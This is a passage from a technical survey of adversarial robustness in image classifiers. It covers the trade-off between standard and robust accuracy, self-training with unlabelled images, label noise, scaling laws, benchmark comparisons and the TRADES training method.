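The Gaussian model explains why robust error is high, but not why adversarial training would make a classifier worse on unchanged inputs. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found a possible reason by studying linear regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class and the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. They assume that the labels contain no noise and that, when several sets of weights fit the training data exactly, the learner picks the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm.

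Their smallest example has three coordinates. Suppose the true weights are $(2, 0, 1)$, and the first two coordinates of an input vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 10. The only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with the correct label 1. The smallest weights that fit it are $(0, 0, 1)$. The first weight is off by 2, which gives a standard error of $2^2 \times 1 = 4$.

Adding the example $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct label, 2, forces the first two weights to add up to 2. The learner chooses the smallest such pair, $(1, 1)$. Both weights are off by 1, so the standard error rises from 4 to $1 + 10 = 11$. The increase is this large because the learner put a false weight on the coordinate that varies most. If both variances were 1, the same example would have halved the error to 2.

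The added example here is not a small perturbation of the first one, but Raghunathan and colleagues also give a case with real perturbations. In it, the true function is a staircase and the learner fits the smoothest curve through its data. With a few training points, the curve is a straight line that follows the staircase well. Adding perturbed copies of those points forces the curve to be flat around each of them, and it then bends far from the staircase where data are scarce.

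With enough data this effect disappears, because only the true weights fit examples that cover every direction. On CIFAR-10, the gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. This is consistent with the explanation, but it doesn't show that the gap would close completely with more data.

The repair they analyse is robust self-training. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, then trains a robust classifier on both sets. In the linear case, this means choosing the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's, among all weights that fit the labelled data and are stable under perturbation. In the three-coordinate example, the unlabelled inputs would show that the second coordinate varies more. The same rule would then split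 the 2 into 1.82 and 0.18, and the error would be 0.36 instead of 11.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its standard error. Because the true weights are among the permitted ones, moving from the ordinary weights to the nearest permitted ones cannot increase the distance to the true weights, measured by the difference in predictions.

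They then tested self-training on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, using the same network design throughout:

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
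| Self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved the standard and adversarial accuracy of both robust methods. They did not remove the trade-off, because ordinary training also benefits from them. PGD training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them, compared in each case with an ordinary model trained on the same images.

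### Why unlabelled images help

Robust error is at most the standard error plus the instability. The labelled data alone already give a low standard error, so a learner can lower robust error by using unlabelled images to reduce instability.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, even poor guesses at the missing labels can be enough to reach low adversarial error. Suppose a first classifier labels two thirds of the new inputs correctly. When the learner averages the inputs using these labels, the correct ones contribute $\frac{2}{3}\theta$ and the wrong ones $-\frac{1}{3}\theta$, so the average is about $\frac{1}{3}\theta$ plus noise that shrinks as inputs accumulate. This estimate is shorter than $\theta$, but a linear classifier depends only on its direction. The learner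 therefore needs only as many labelled examples as low standard error requires, and unlabelled examples can supply the additional data needed for low adversarial error.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes and a further class for everything else, and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images in each of the ten. Self-training with these images reached 62.5% robust accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without them. The first 100,000 images gave about half of the gain. With all 500,000 extra images, 8,000 labelled images were enough to beat a robust model trained on all 50,000 labels.

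Their SVHN experiment added the dataset's 531,000 extra images with and without labels, to separate the effect of the images from that of the labels. With only the 73,000 labelled images, robust accuracy at radius 4/255 was 75.3%. Adding the extra images without labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding the labels as well raised it only to 86.4%.

Uesato and colleagues found much the same with very few labels. On CIFAR-10, training with 4,000 labelled images gave 32.5% robust accuracy. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, and adding the same images with labels raised it to 55.5%, so the images gave about 94% of the improvement even without their labels. The researchers also replaced some of the labels guessed for the unlabelled images with random wrong ones. Even when half were wrong, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points.

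The effect of adding training images depends on which images are added. When Uesato and colleagues increased their selection from Tiny Images from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy under their strongest attack fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, and standard accuracy fell from 85.9% to 78.3%. They attribute the drop to images that belong to none of the ten classes. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a gain of 1.83 points for the same increase with a different selection of images. Later work has also used generated images as extra training data.

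### Fitting wrong labels

Large networks can fit every label in a training set, including the wrong ones, often with little increase in standard error. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Robust error can increase much more, because each wrong label the model fits creates a misclassified point that small perturbations of nearby inputs can reach.

A theorem in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) shows how fitting wrong labels can raise robust error. Suppose inputs fall into 100 equally likely clusters. Each cluster contains a single class and is small enough that an attacker can move any input to any other point in the same cluster. If 1% of the recorded labels are wrong at random, 76,000 training examples are enough to put at least one wrong label in every cluster with 95% probability. Every classifier that fits all the labels then has a robust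 error of 100%. Its standard error can still be zero, because it may be wrong only at the exact positions of the mislabelled examples.

Sanyal and colleagues made a dataset by adding random noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. At one noise level, test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while the error under attack rose sharply. The network fitted the correct labels first, and at that stage there were few adversarial examples. They became common once it had also fitted the wrong labels, which may be one reason why stopping training early improves robustness. On the full MNIST dataset, too, random labels raised the error under attack much faster than the standard error. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) concludes from theory that fitting noise can make adversarial risk grow extremely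 large even when the true function is robust.

The clusters are a strong assumption. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, showed that it isn't needed if the inputs come from a bounded region. If $N$ balls of half the attack radius cover the region and a share $\nu$ of the labels is wrong, then $8N/\nu$ examples, times a factor that grows only like $\log N$, guarantee a robust error of at least 25% for every classifier that fits them all. But $N$ grows exponentially with the dimension. For MNIST at radius 0.2, they estimate that the guarantee requires roughly $10^{784}$ examples, whereas real networks show the effect with 50,000.

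In high dimensions, training examples lie far apart, so a classifier can fit each wrong label inside a tiny region that attackers almost never reach. Paleka and Sanyal prove that such classifiers exist for points on a sphere, even when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension. No general theorem can therefore show that fitting wrong labels always causes large adversarial error, and the damage in practice must come from how networks fit them. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks change their prediction over a much larger region than necessary, mostly in directions where natural images do not vary.

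Human labelling mistakes also do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal used a version of CIFAR-10 that people had relabelled, with about 9% of the labels wrong after a majority vote. An ordinary network that fitted those labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, and clearly more robust than one trained with 9% random errors. People tend to mislabel unusual images, and few other images are similar enough to be affected. Wrong labels are a proven cause of vulnerability, but probably not the main one on CIFAR-10, since ordinary networks trained on the original labels also fail almost completely against perturbations of size 8/255.

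### Unusual images and perturbed labels

Adversarial training makes a network somewhat less likely to fit wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, about 9,000 training images. An ordinary network fitted all of these labels. An adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels, but 994 of the 997 training labels it failed to fit were among the random ones.

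A robust network's resistance to memorising mislabelled examples can also lower its standard accuracy. To a learning algorithm, a single training picture of an unusual kind of cat looks much like a mislabelled dog. An ordinary network memorises the picture and then recognises similar cats in the test set, whereas a robust one may not memorise it. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical training and test images that an adversarially trained network got wrong and an ordinary one got right. They also found that the training images adversarially trained networks misclassify are more unusual than average, as measured by how much a model's chance of classifying an image correctly depends on having trained on it. More training examples of each unusual kind should reduce this loss of accuracy.

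Adversarial training also adds its own label noise, because it gives each perturbed input the label of the original. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with means $\pm 2\sigma$ and a radius of $0.5\sigma$, an input at $0.25\sigma$ belongs to the upper class with probability 73%. An attack can move it to $-0.25\sigma$, where natural inputs belong to that class only 27% of the time. The original label is still the right target for robust error, but it is usually wrong there for standard error. A simple threshold is unaffected because the effects on the two sides balance, but a network flexible enough to fit individual perturbed examples will make mistakes on unchanged inputs near the boundary. For photographs at the usual radius, this should matter mainly for images that are already ambiguous.

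### Wrong labels in the test set

Errors in test labels distort the measurements. If a share $\nu$ of the labels is wrong, a perfect classifier has a measured standard error of $\nu$, while a classifier that repeats the dataset's mistakes has a measured standard error lower than its true one. In either case, the measured standard error is within $\nu$ of the true one.

Wrong labels affect measured robust error less than standard error. If a perturbation can change the classifier's answer on an image, that image counts as a failure whatever its label, so wrong labels affect robust error only on images where the answer is stable. For example, an undefended network with an instability of 100%, meaning that its answer can be changed on every image, has a measured robust error of 100% whether or not the labels are right.

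*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are mislabelled or inaccurate. The share in the CIFAR-10 test set is probably much lower. The best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison agrees with about 99.5% of the test set's 10,000 labels, so if 3.3% of them (330) were wrong, the model would have to match at least 280 of the wrong labels.

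If 1% of the test labels are wrong, the measured difference in standard accuracy between two models could be off by up to two points. The error would be that large if one model repeated every wrong label and the other gave the true answer each time. The most robust model in that comparison is 5.9 points less accurate than the best undefended one, so at least 3.9 points of the gap would remain. Wrong labels could plausibly exaggerate the gap somewhat, because adversarially trained networks are less likely to learn a dataset's odd labels.

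### How large a model must be

A model that fits noisy labels can be smooth only if it has enough parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest change in a model's output per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a model with $p$ parameters, they prove that fitting the labels more closely than the noise allows requires

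$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely the model fits.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. If inputs concentrate as Gaussian inputs do, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all of them, so it is very unlikely to match labels that vary at random. The probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions. For at least one of them to have a fair chance of fitting, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law $L \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/p}$.

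If the law applied to CIFAR-10 with its full 3072 dimensions, a model with as many parameters as training images would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, up to constants. Reducing the Lipschitz constant to about 1 would take $nd$ parameters, or roughly 150 million. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke use a smaller effective dimension in their estimates. For MNIST, they estimate 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion, at a time when robust networks had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative.

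The law depends on how the inputs are distributed. Without the concentration assumption, Wu and colleagues can prove only $L \gtrsim \sqrt{n/p}$, which would allow a smooth fit with about as many parameters as examples. They note that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, far fewer than the 150 million the law gives. They also prove that if $n$ grows faster than exponentially with $d$, no model of any size can fit noisy labels smoothly, because examples with conflicting labels end up too close together. Both bounds apply only to models that fit the training data below the noise level. More data therefore hurt a model that fits the noise, but they help in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where every label is correct.

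A Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for a classifier. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger and leaves every answer unchanged. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore use the average $\ell_2$ distance $D$ from an input to the decision boundary. Under similar assumptions about the inputs, they prove that a classifier which fits its training labels better than the best available classifier fits the distribution has

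$$D \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

when $d$ is large and $p$ is at least $n$. A model with about as many parameters as examples therefore has an average distance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, and raising it to order 1 again requires about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with the width of the network.

Robust error must also be high when the average distance $D$ to the boundary is small. At most a fraction $D/r$ of inputs can be farther than $r$ from the boundary, since otherwise the average would exceed $D$. Instability at radius $r$ is therefore at least $1 - D/r$, and robust error is at least as high. For example, if $D = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$, robust error is at least 80%.

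Making a network larger improves its robustness when the training method can use the extra size, but size alone is not enough, as the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the self-training experiments show. Uesato and colleagues found that their 34-layer network, trained with 200,000 extra images, had low robust accuracy even on its training data. Under the strongest attack, it scored 53.4% on the test set, less than a percentage point above TRADES without the extra images. A 106-layer network trained on the same data reached 56.3%.

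## The accuracy cost measured on image benchmarks

Papers on defended classifiers usually report standard and robust accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. Bunzel's VanillaBench compares 186 defended models from four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinarily trained ones. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the average defended model is 12.0 points less accurate on unchanged images than the best ordinary model, and 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

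### The gap to ordinary models

Bunzel took the best and median accuracies of ordinary models from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. The matched comparison instead uses the published accuracy of each defended model's architecture, or of a similar one.

| Dataset and radius | Defended models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below best ordinary model | Points below median ordinary model | Points below matched design |
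|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The best ordinary models set a high bar for comparison because they could learn from huge outside datasets. CoCa, which holds the ImageNet record of 91.0%, was trained on billions of other images, whereas 29 of the 30 defended ImageNet models used no extra data. Bunzel also calculated the gaps without such ordinary models, but the record stayed the same on all three datasets, so the filter evidently failed to exclude some of them. The matched comparison is closer to the accuracy lost through robust training itself.

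However, 94 of the 184 matches are proxies, because Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for the exact design. Many CIFAR-10 entries are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks. Bunzel compares the 70-layer WideResNet with a 40-layer one that is half as wide and scores 95.34%. If the larger network would score higher than that with ordinary training, the true gap is larger than the measured one. When only exact matches are counted, the gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks (41 models), 4.0 under $\ell_2$ attacks (9 models) and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (10 models). All 30 ImageNet matches are exact.

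Even models with the same architecture can differ in training data. RobustBench lists an undefended WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the basic width) with 94.78% standard accuracy. The same design reaches 92.44% after robust training with 20 million generated images. This 2.3-point gap may understate the accuracy lost to robust training, because ordinary training might also have gained from the generated images, as it did from extra images in the self-training experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues.

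Averages over all years also include many outdated models. The ten most robust models on each leaderboard trail the best ordinary model in standard accuracy by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 5.7 under $\ell_2$ attacks, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The gap is largest on CIFAR-100 whichever ordinary baseline is used. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, which probably matters more for robust training than for ordinary training. On ImageNet, the mean standard accuracy of newly published defended models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the highest accuracy of any ordinary model rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

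### The best models since 2024

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, has since lost its lead. It uses MeanSparse, an added step that suppresses small fluctuations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. An attack that replaces this step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients cut the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, raising its boundary error from 18.3% to at least 20.5%. The network without MeanSparse has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so the apparent improvement has disappeared. It also disappeared for another MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10 and for one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

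The unmodified network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 93.68% standard accuracy. As of April 2026 it led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which had no entries from 2025 or 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June.

A model outside the leaderboard does better on both measures. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a large Vision Transformer with TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images. On CIFAR-10 its standard accuracy was 95.76%, 3.7 points below the best ordinary model, and its robust accuracy was 74.97%. On CIFAR-100 a model of the same design reached 82.45% standard and 44.07% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leaderboard's first entry.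 An attack tailored to these models could lower the robust figures, which come from AutoAttack, although a standard transformer has no added step like the one in MeanSparse.

Much new work uses smaller networks and reports smaller changes in accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that rescales a network's internal signals. On an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, the module raised robust accuracy from 44.28% to 47.28% and lowered standard accuracy from 85.04% to 84.37%. Of the seven earlier add-ons tested on the same network, five lowered standard accuracy, while two raised both robust and standard accuracy, the latter by about half a point.

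### Comparing published models and retraining one

Whether the more accurate of two published models tends to be less robust is a different question from whether robust training lowers a given network's accuracy. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, asked the first question about 18 ImageNet networks, none of them adversarially trained. For each network, they measured the average size of the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change their attack needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong class. They fitted the formula

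$$\text{size} = 0.029\,\ln(\text{standard error}) + 0.062,$$

which gives about 0.038 of the colour range for AlexNet, with 56.9% standard accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, with 82.7%. Halving the standard error reduces the size by about 0.02.

This line is weaker evidence of a conflict than it appears, because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six networks, chosen because no other network beat them on both measures. Among networks chosen this way, the more accurate ones must be less robust, regardless of the other networks' results. Outside this group, a small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the most vulnerable networks. Deeper versions of the same design tended to be more accurate and also slightly more robust under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

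Among adversarially trained models, standard and robust accuracy rise together. The table groups the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench by the lowest robust accuracy measured under any listed attack.

| Robust accuracy | Models | Mean standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65% or more | 14 | 92.8% |
| 60–65% | 19 | 89.0% |
| 55–60% | 26 | 87.2% |
| 50–55% | 15 | 85.6% |
| 40–50% | 12 | 84.9% |

The 12 models with robust accuracy below 40% do not fit the pattern, since their median standard accuracy is 90.1%. Four of them have a robust accuracy below 2%, so their training gave them almost no protection and barely reduced their standard accuracy. Among ImageNet models with real defences, standard accuracy also rises with robust accuracy. In *EasyRobust* (2025), VGG13, an old design, had the lowest standard and robust accuracy (49.14% and 23.08%), and a small Vision Transformer scored higher on both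 than a 50-layer convolutional network of similar size.

Experiments by Wu, Song and colleagues show that standard and robust accuracy can rise together, even though robust training can lower standard accuracy. When they retrained one transformer with different weights on the TRADES penalty for instability, raising the weight from 2 to 6 lowered standard accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with a weight of 3 and then fell to 70.69%, so raising the weight beyond 3 lowered both. By contrast, a larger network and longer training raised standard accuracy from 94.35% to 95.76% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%. Generated images helped even more. In a shorter run, replacing 90% of the real images with generated ones raised standard accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% and accuracy under PGD from 56.9% to 73.8%.

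Published models differ in size, data and training time, and improvements in these can raise standard accuracy by more than the defence lowers it. Among the WideResNet-28-10 entries, the best robust accuracy rose from 59.53% in 2019 to 67.73% in 2024, and the standard accuracy of those two models rose from 89.69% to 92.16%. But none of the defended versions reaches the undefended model's standard accuracy of 94.78%.

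Standard and robust accuracy are partly linked by definition, because every input misclassified without perturbation also counts as a robust error. Robust error fell by 29.7 points between the 2018 leaderboard entry from Mądry and colleagues and the leading entry from Bartoldson and colleagues. Lower standard error accounts for 6.5 of those points, and lower boundary error (inputs classified correctly until they are perturbed) accounts for 23.1.

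### How much more scale could achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger networks and more images could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. Seven generator settings produced images of different quality, measured by FID, a score that is lower when the images resemble real ones more closely.

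They then fitted three kinds of scaling law, formulas that predict a network's loss from the resources used to train it. The first kind fits the lowest loss at each amount of computation. The second gives the loss for $N$ parameters and $D$ images as

$$L = \frac{a}{N^s} + \frac{b}{D^t} + L_\infty,$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Both $b$ and $L_\infty$ depend on image quality. The third kind also lets poor image quality limit how much a larger dataset can help. The second and third kinds gave similar values for $L_\infty$, about 0.55 with one of the best available generators and 0.48 to 0.52 with perfect images. When the researchers converted loss into accuracy, the second law predicted a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy.

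The laws worked well within the range of the experiments. The second law predicted losses on images from two generator settings left out of the fit. The laws also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation spent on it. A network with 79 million parameters and the same training budget beat it, with 71.59% robust accuracy against 70.69%. When the images are good, the best use of more computation is to increase the numbers of parameters and images at about the same rate.

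The ceiling is extrapolated from networks trained with far less computation. The researchers estimate that reaching the human level, which they also put near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$, roughly a billionth as many. The laws also describe only WideResNets. Another design may follow a different curve, since the later transformer is 1.3 points more robust than their best network. It is still 15 points below the predicted ceiling.

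*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that across many vision models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 13-point lower attack success rate. The attacks used masks, random noise and image corruptions, so the result does not test the forecast for worst-case perturbations.

### What people see in the attacked images

AutoAttack caused Bartoldson and colleagues' best network to misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals. On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would get the other 7,371 right, the researchers estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling laws. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 is 85.31%.

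This agreement is less striking than it looks. The people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the originals, so about a third of their errors would remain without any attack. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. The attack seems to have changed the true label of these images, which number about 284, or 2.8% of the test set. Under the error-region definition, the network's answers on them would count as correct. A change of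 8/255 seems to be enough to alter what people see in some images, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had cited 25/255 as enough to do so reliably.

Invalid images explain only a minority of the network's failures. Removing them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% but also raises estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

The test had only three human participants, and later evidence on the same point is informal. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), people at a lecture saw images changed by at most 8/255, such as a house that a network classified as a road. When given a short list of classes, they chose the one the attacker was targeting.

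Robust networks can share some mistakes with people without classifying images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently classified differently. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers. Each network matched individual choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because every choice matched exactly one of the two networks, but no network did clearly better than the others. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

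## Training methods that balance the two errors

Robust error is the sum of standard error and boundary error, so a training method could try to lower both, with a weight that sets their relative importance. Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of errors directly, because a tiny change to a network's parameters almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The gradient of the error count is therefore zero almost everywhere. Minimising the count is also NP-hard in general, even without an attacker. Training methods instead minimise a surrogate, which is a smooth loss that stands in for the count.

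### A smooth upper bound on robust error

Suppose the classes are $-1$ and $+1$, and the network computes a score $f(x)$ for each input and predicts the class from the sign of the score. If $y$ is the true class, the product $f(x)y$ is positive when the prediction is correct. A surrogate loss $\phi$ is a function of this product that is high for negative values and low for large positive ones. Two common choices are the hinge loss, $\max\{1 - f(x)y,\, 0\}$, and the logistic loss, $\log_2(1 + e^{-f(x)y})$.

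Lowering a surrogate is useful only if it leads to the right answers. Let $\eta$ be the probability that an input belongs to class $+1$. A score of $s$ then has an expected loss of

$$\eta\,\phi(s) + (1 - \eta)\,\phi(-s).$$

The loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever $\eta$ differs from one half, scores that disagree with the Bayes classifier cannot bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to its minimum. With the hinge loss and $\eta = 0.7$, the minimum expected loss is 0.6, at a score of 1, and the expected loss is at least 1 for any score of zero or below. The difference of 0.4 equals the increase in the probability of error, from 30% to 70%, if the network answers $-1$ instead of $1$. For the hinge loss, the standard error therefore exceeds the Bayes error by at most as much as the average loss exceeds its minimum. For other calibrated losses, an increasing function $\psi$ converts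 one excess into the other.

Let $L(f)$ be the average surrogate loss and $L^*$ its minimum. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for any $\lambda > 0$,

$$R - E^* \;\leq\; \psi^{-1}\big(L(f) - L^*\big) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)f(x')}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

The first term bounds the excess standard error, and the second bounds the instability $S$. If an attacker can change the answer at $x$, then some $f(x')$ is zero or has the opposite sign to $f(x)$, so their product is at most zero. These losses are at least 1 when the product is at most zero, so every unstable input adds at least 1 to the second term. The theorem is therefore a smooth version of $R \leq E + S$.

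Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as the tightest possible because, for any value of $R - E^*$ from 0 to 1, they can construct a distribution, a classifier and a $\lambda$ for which its two sides are almost equal. No smaller bound in terms of the same quantities can hold for every distribution, but this one may still be loose on a given dataset. They tested it by training networks to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. The left side was about 0.6% and the right side about 1.2%.

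### A TRADES training step

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues based on this bound, drops $\psi^{-1}$ and uses $\lambda$ to balance the terms. With many classes, the network outputs a probability for each class, and the first term becomes the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of its probability for the recorded label. The second term is usually the KL divergence between the outputs for the original and perturbed images, which is zero when the two outputs are identical.

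For each image in a batch, the program first adds a tiny amount of random noise. Without this noise, the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images would be the same and the gradient of their difference would be zero, so the search could not start. The program then takes ten steps of PGD to find the perturbation within the radius that most changes the output. It multiplies the resulting divergence by $1/\lambda$, adds the cross-entropy on the unchanged image, and adjusts the network to lower the total.

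Suppose the network assigns a picture of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and the search finds a perturbation that lowers the cat probability to 40%. The cross-entropy on the original picture is 0.11, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.55. With a weight of 6 on the divergence, the total loss is about 3.4, nearly all of it from the divergence term.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

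| Weight ($1/\lambda$) | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

As the weight grows, each point of robust error removed adds more standard error. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 4.3 points of standard error and removes 18.2 points of robust error, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 5.3 and removes only 6.0. On MNIST at radius 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

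A larger network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using a weight of 6, had 84.92% standard accuracy and 56.43% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy to 53.08%. AutoAttack also lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' standard adversarially trained network from 47.04% to 44.04%, so TRADES kept its lead of about nine points.

Much of that lead may not come from the TRADES loss. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy often falls on test images while still rising on training images, which is called robust overfitting. In Croce and Hein's comparison, a network whose standard adversarial training was stopped early reached 85.34% standard and 53.42% robust accuracy. Both figures were slightly better than those of the TRADES network, but the early-stopped network was twice as wide. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found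 that the code for the two methods also differed in weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), in the starting point of the attack and in how the network normalised its internal signals during the attack. A fair comparison needs to hold such details fixed.

### Examples that the network already gets wrong

Standard adversarial training penalises wrong answers on perturbed images, while TRADES penalises answers that change when the image is perturbed. The two penalties discourage the same failures on images that the network classifies correctly before perturbation, but they differ on images it already misclassifies.

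Suppose the network gives a cat picture only a 10% probability of "cat", and a perturbation would raise this to 60%. The perturbation corrects the mistake, but the divergence between the two predictions is 0.55, the same as in the earlier example, where a perturbation made a correct answer wrong. The second term of TRADES therefore discourages the correction, and only the cross-entropy on the unchanged image pushes the network towards "cat". Standard adversarial training instead searches for a perturbation that makes "cat" even less probable and trains the network to answer "cat" on the perturbed image. This difference fits Tao and colleagues' finding that stronger TRADES penalties left fewer mistakes that a perturbation could correct.

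Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much misclassified training examples affect robustness. They adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-10, selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified without perturbation, and retrained it with those images left unperturbed. Robust accuracy dropped sharply, but it changed little when they instead left the same number of correctly classified images unperturbed. Besides penalising wrong predictions, they tried penalising predictions that changed under perturbation. This improved robustness more when applied to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones.

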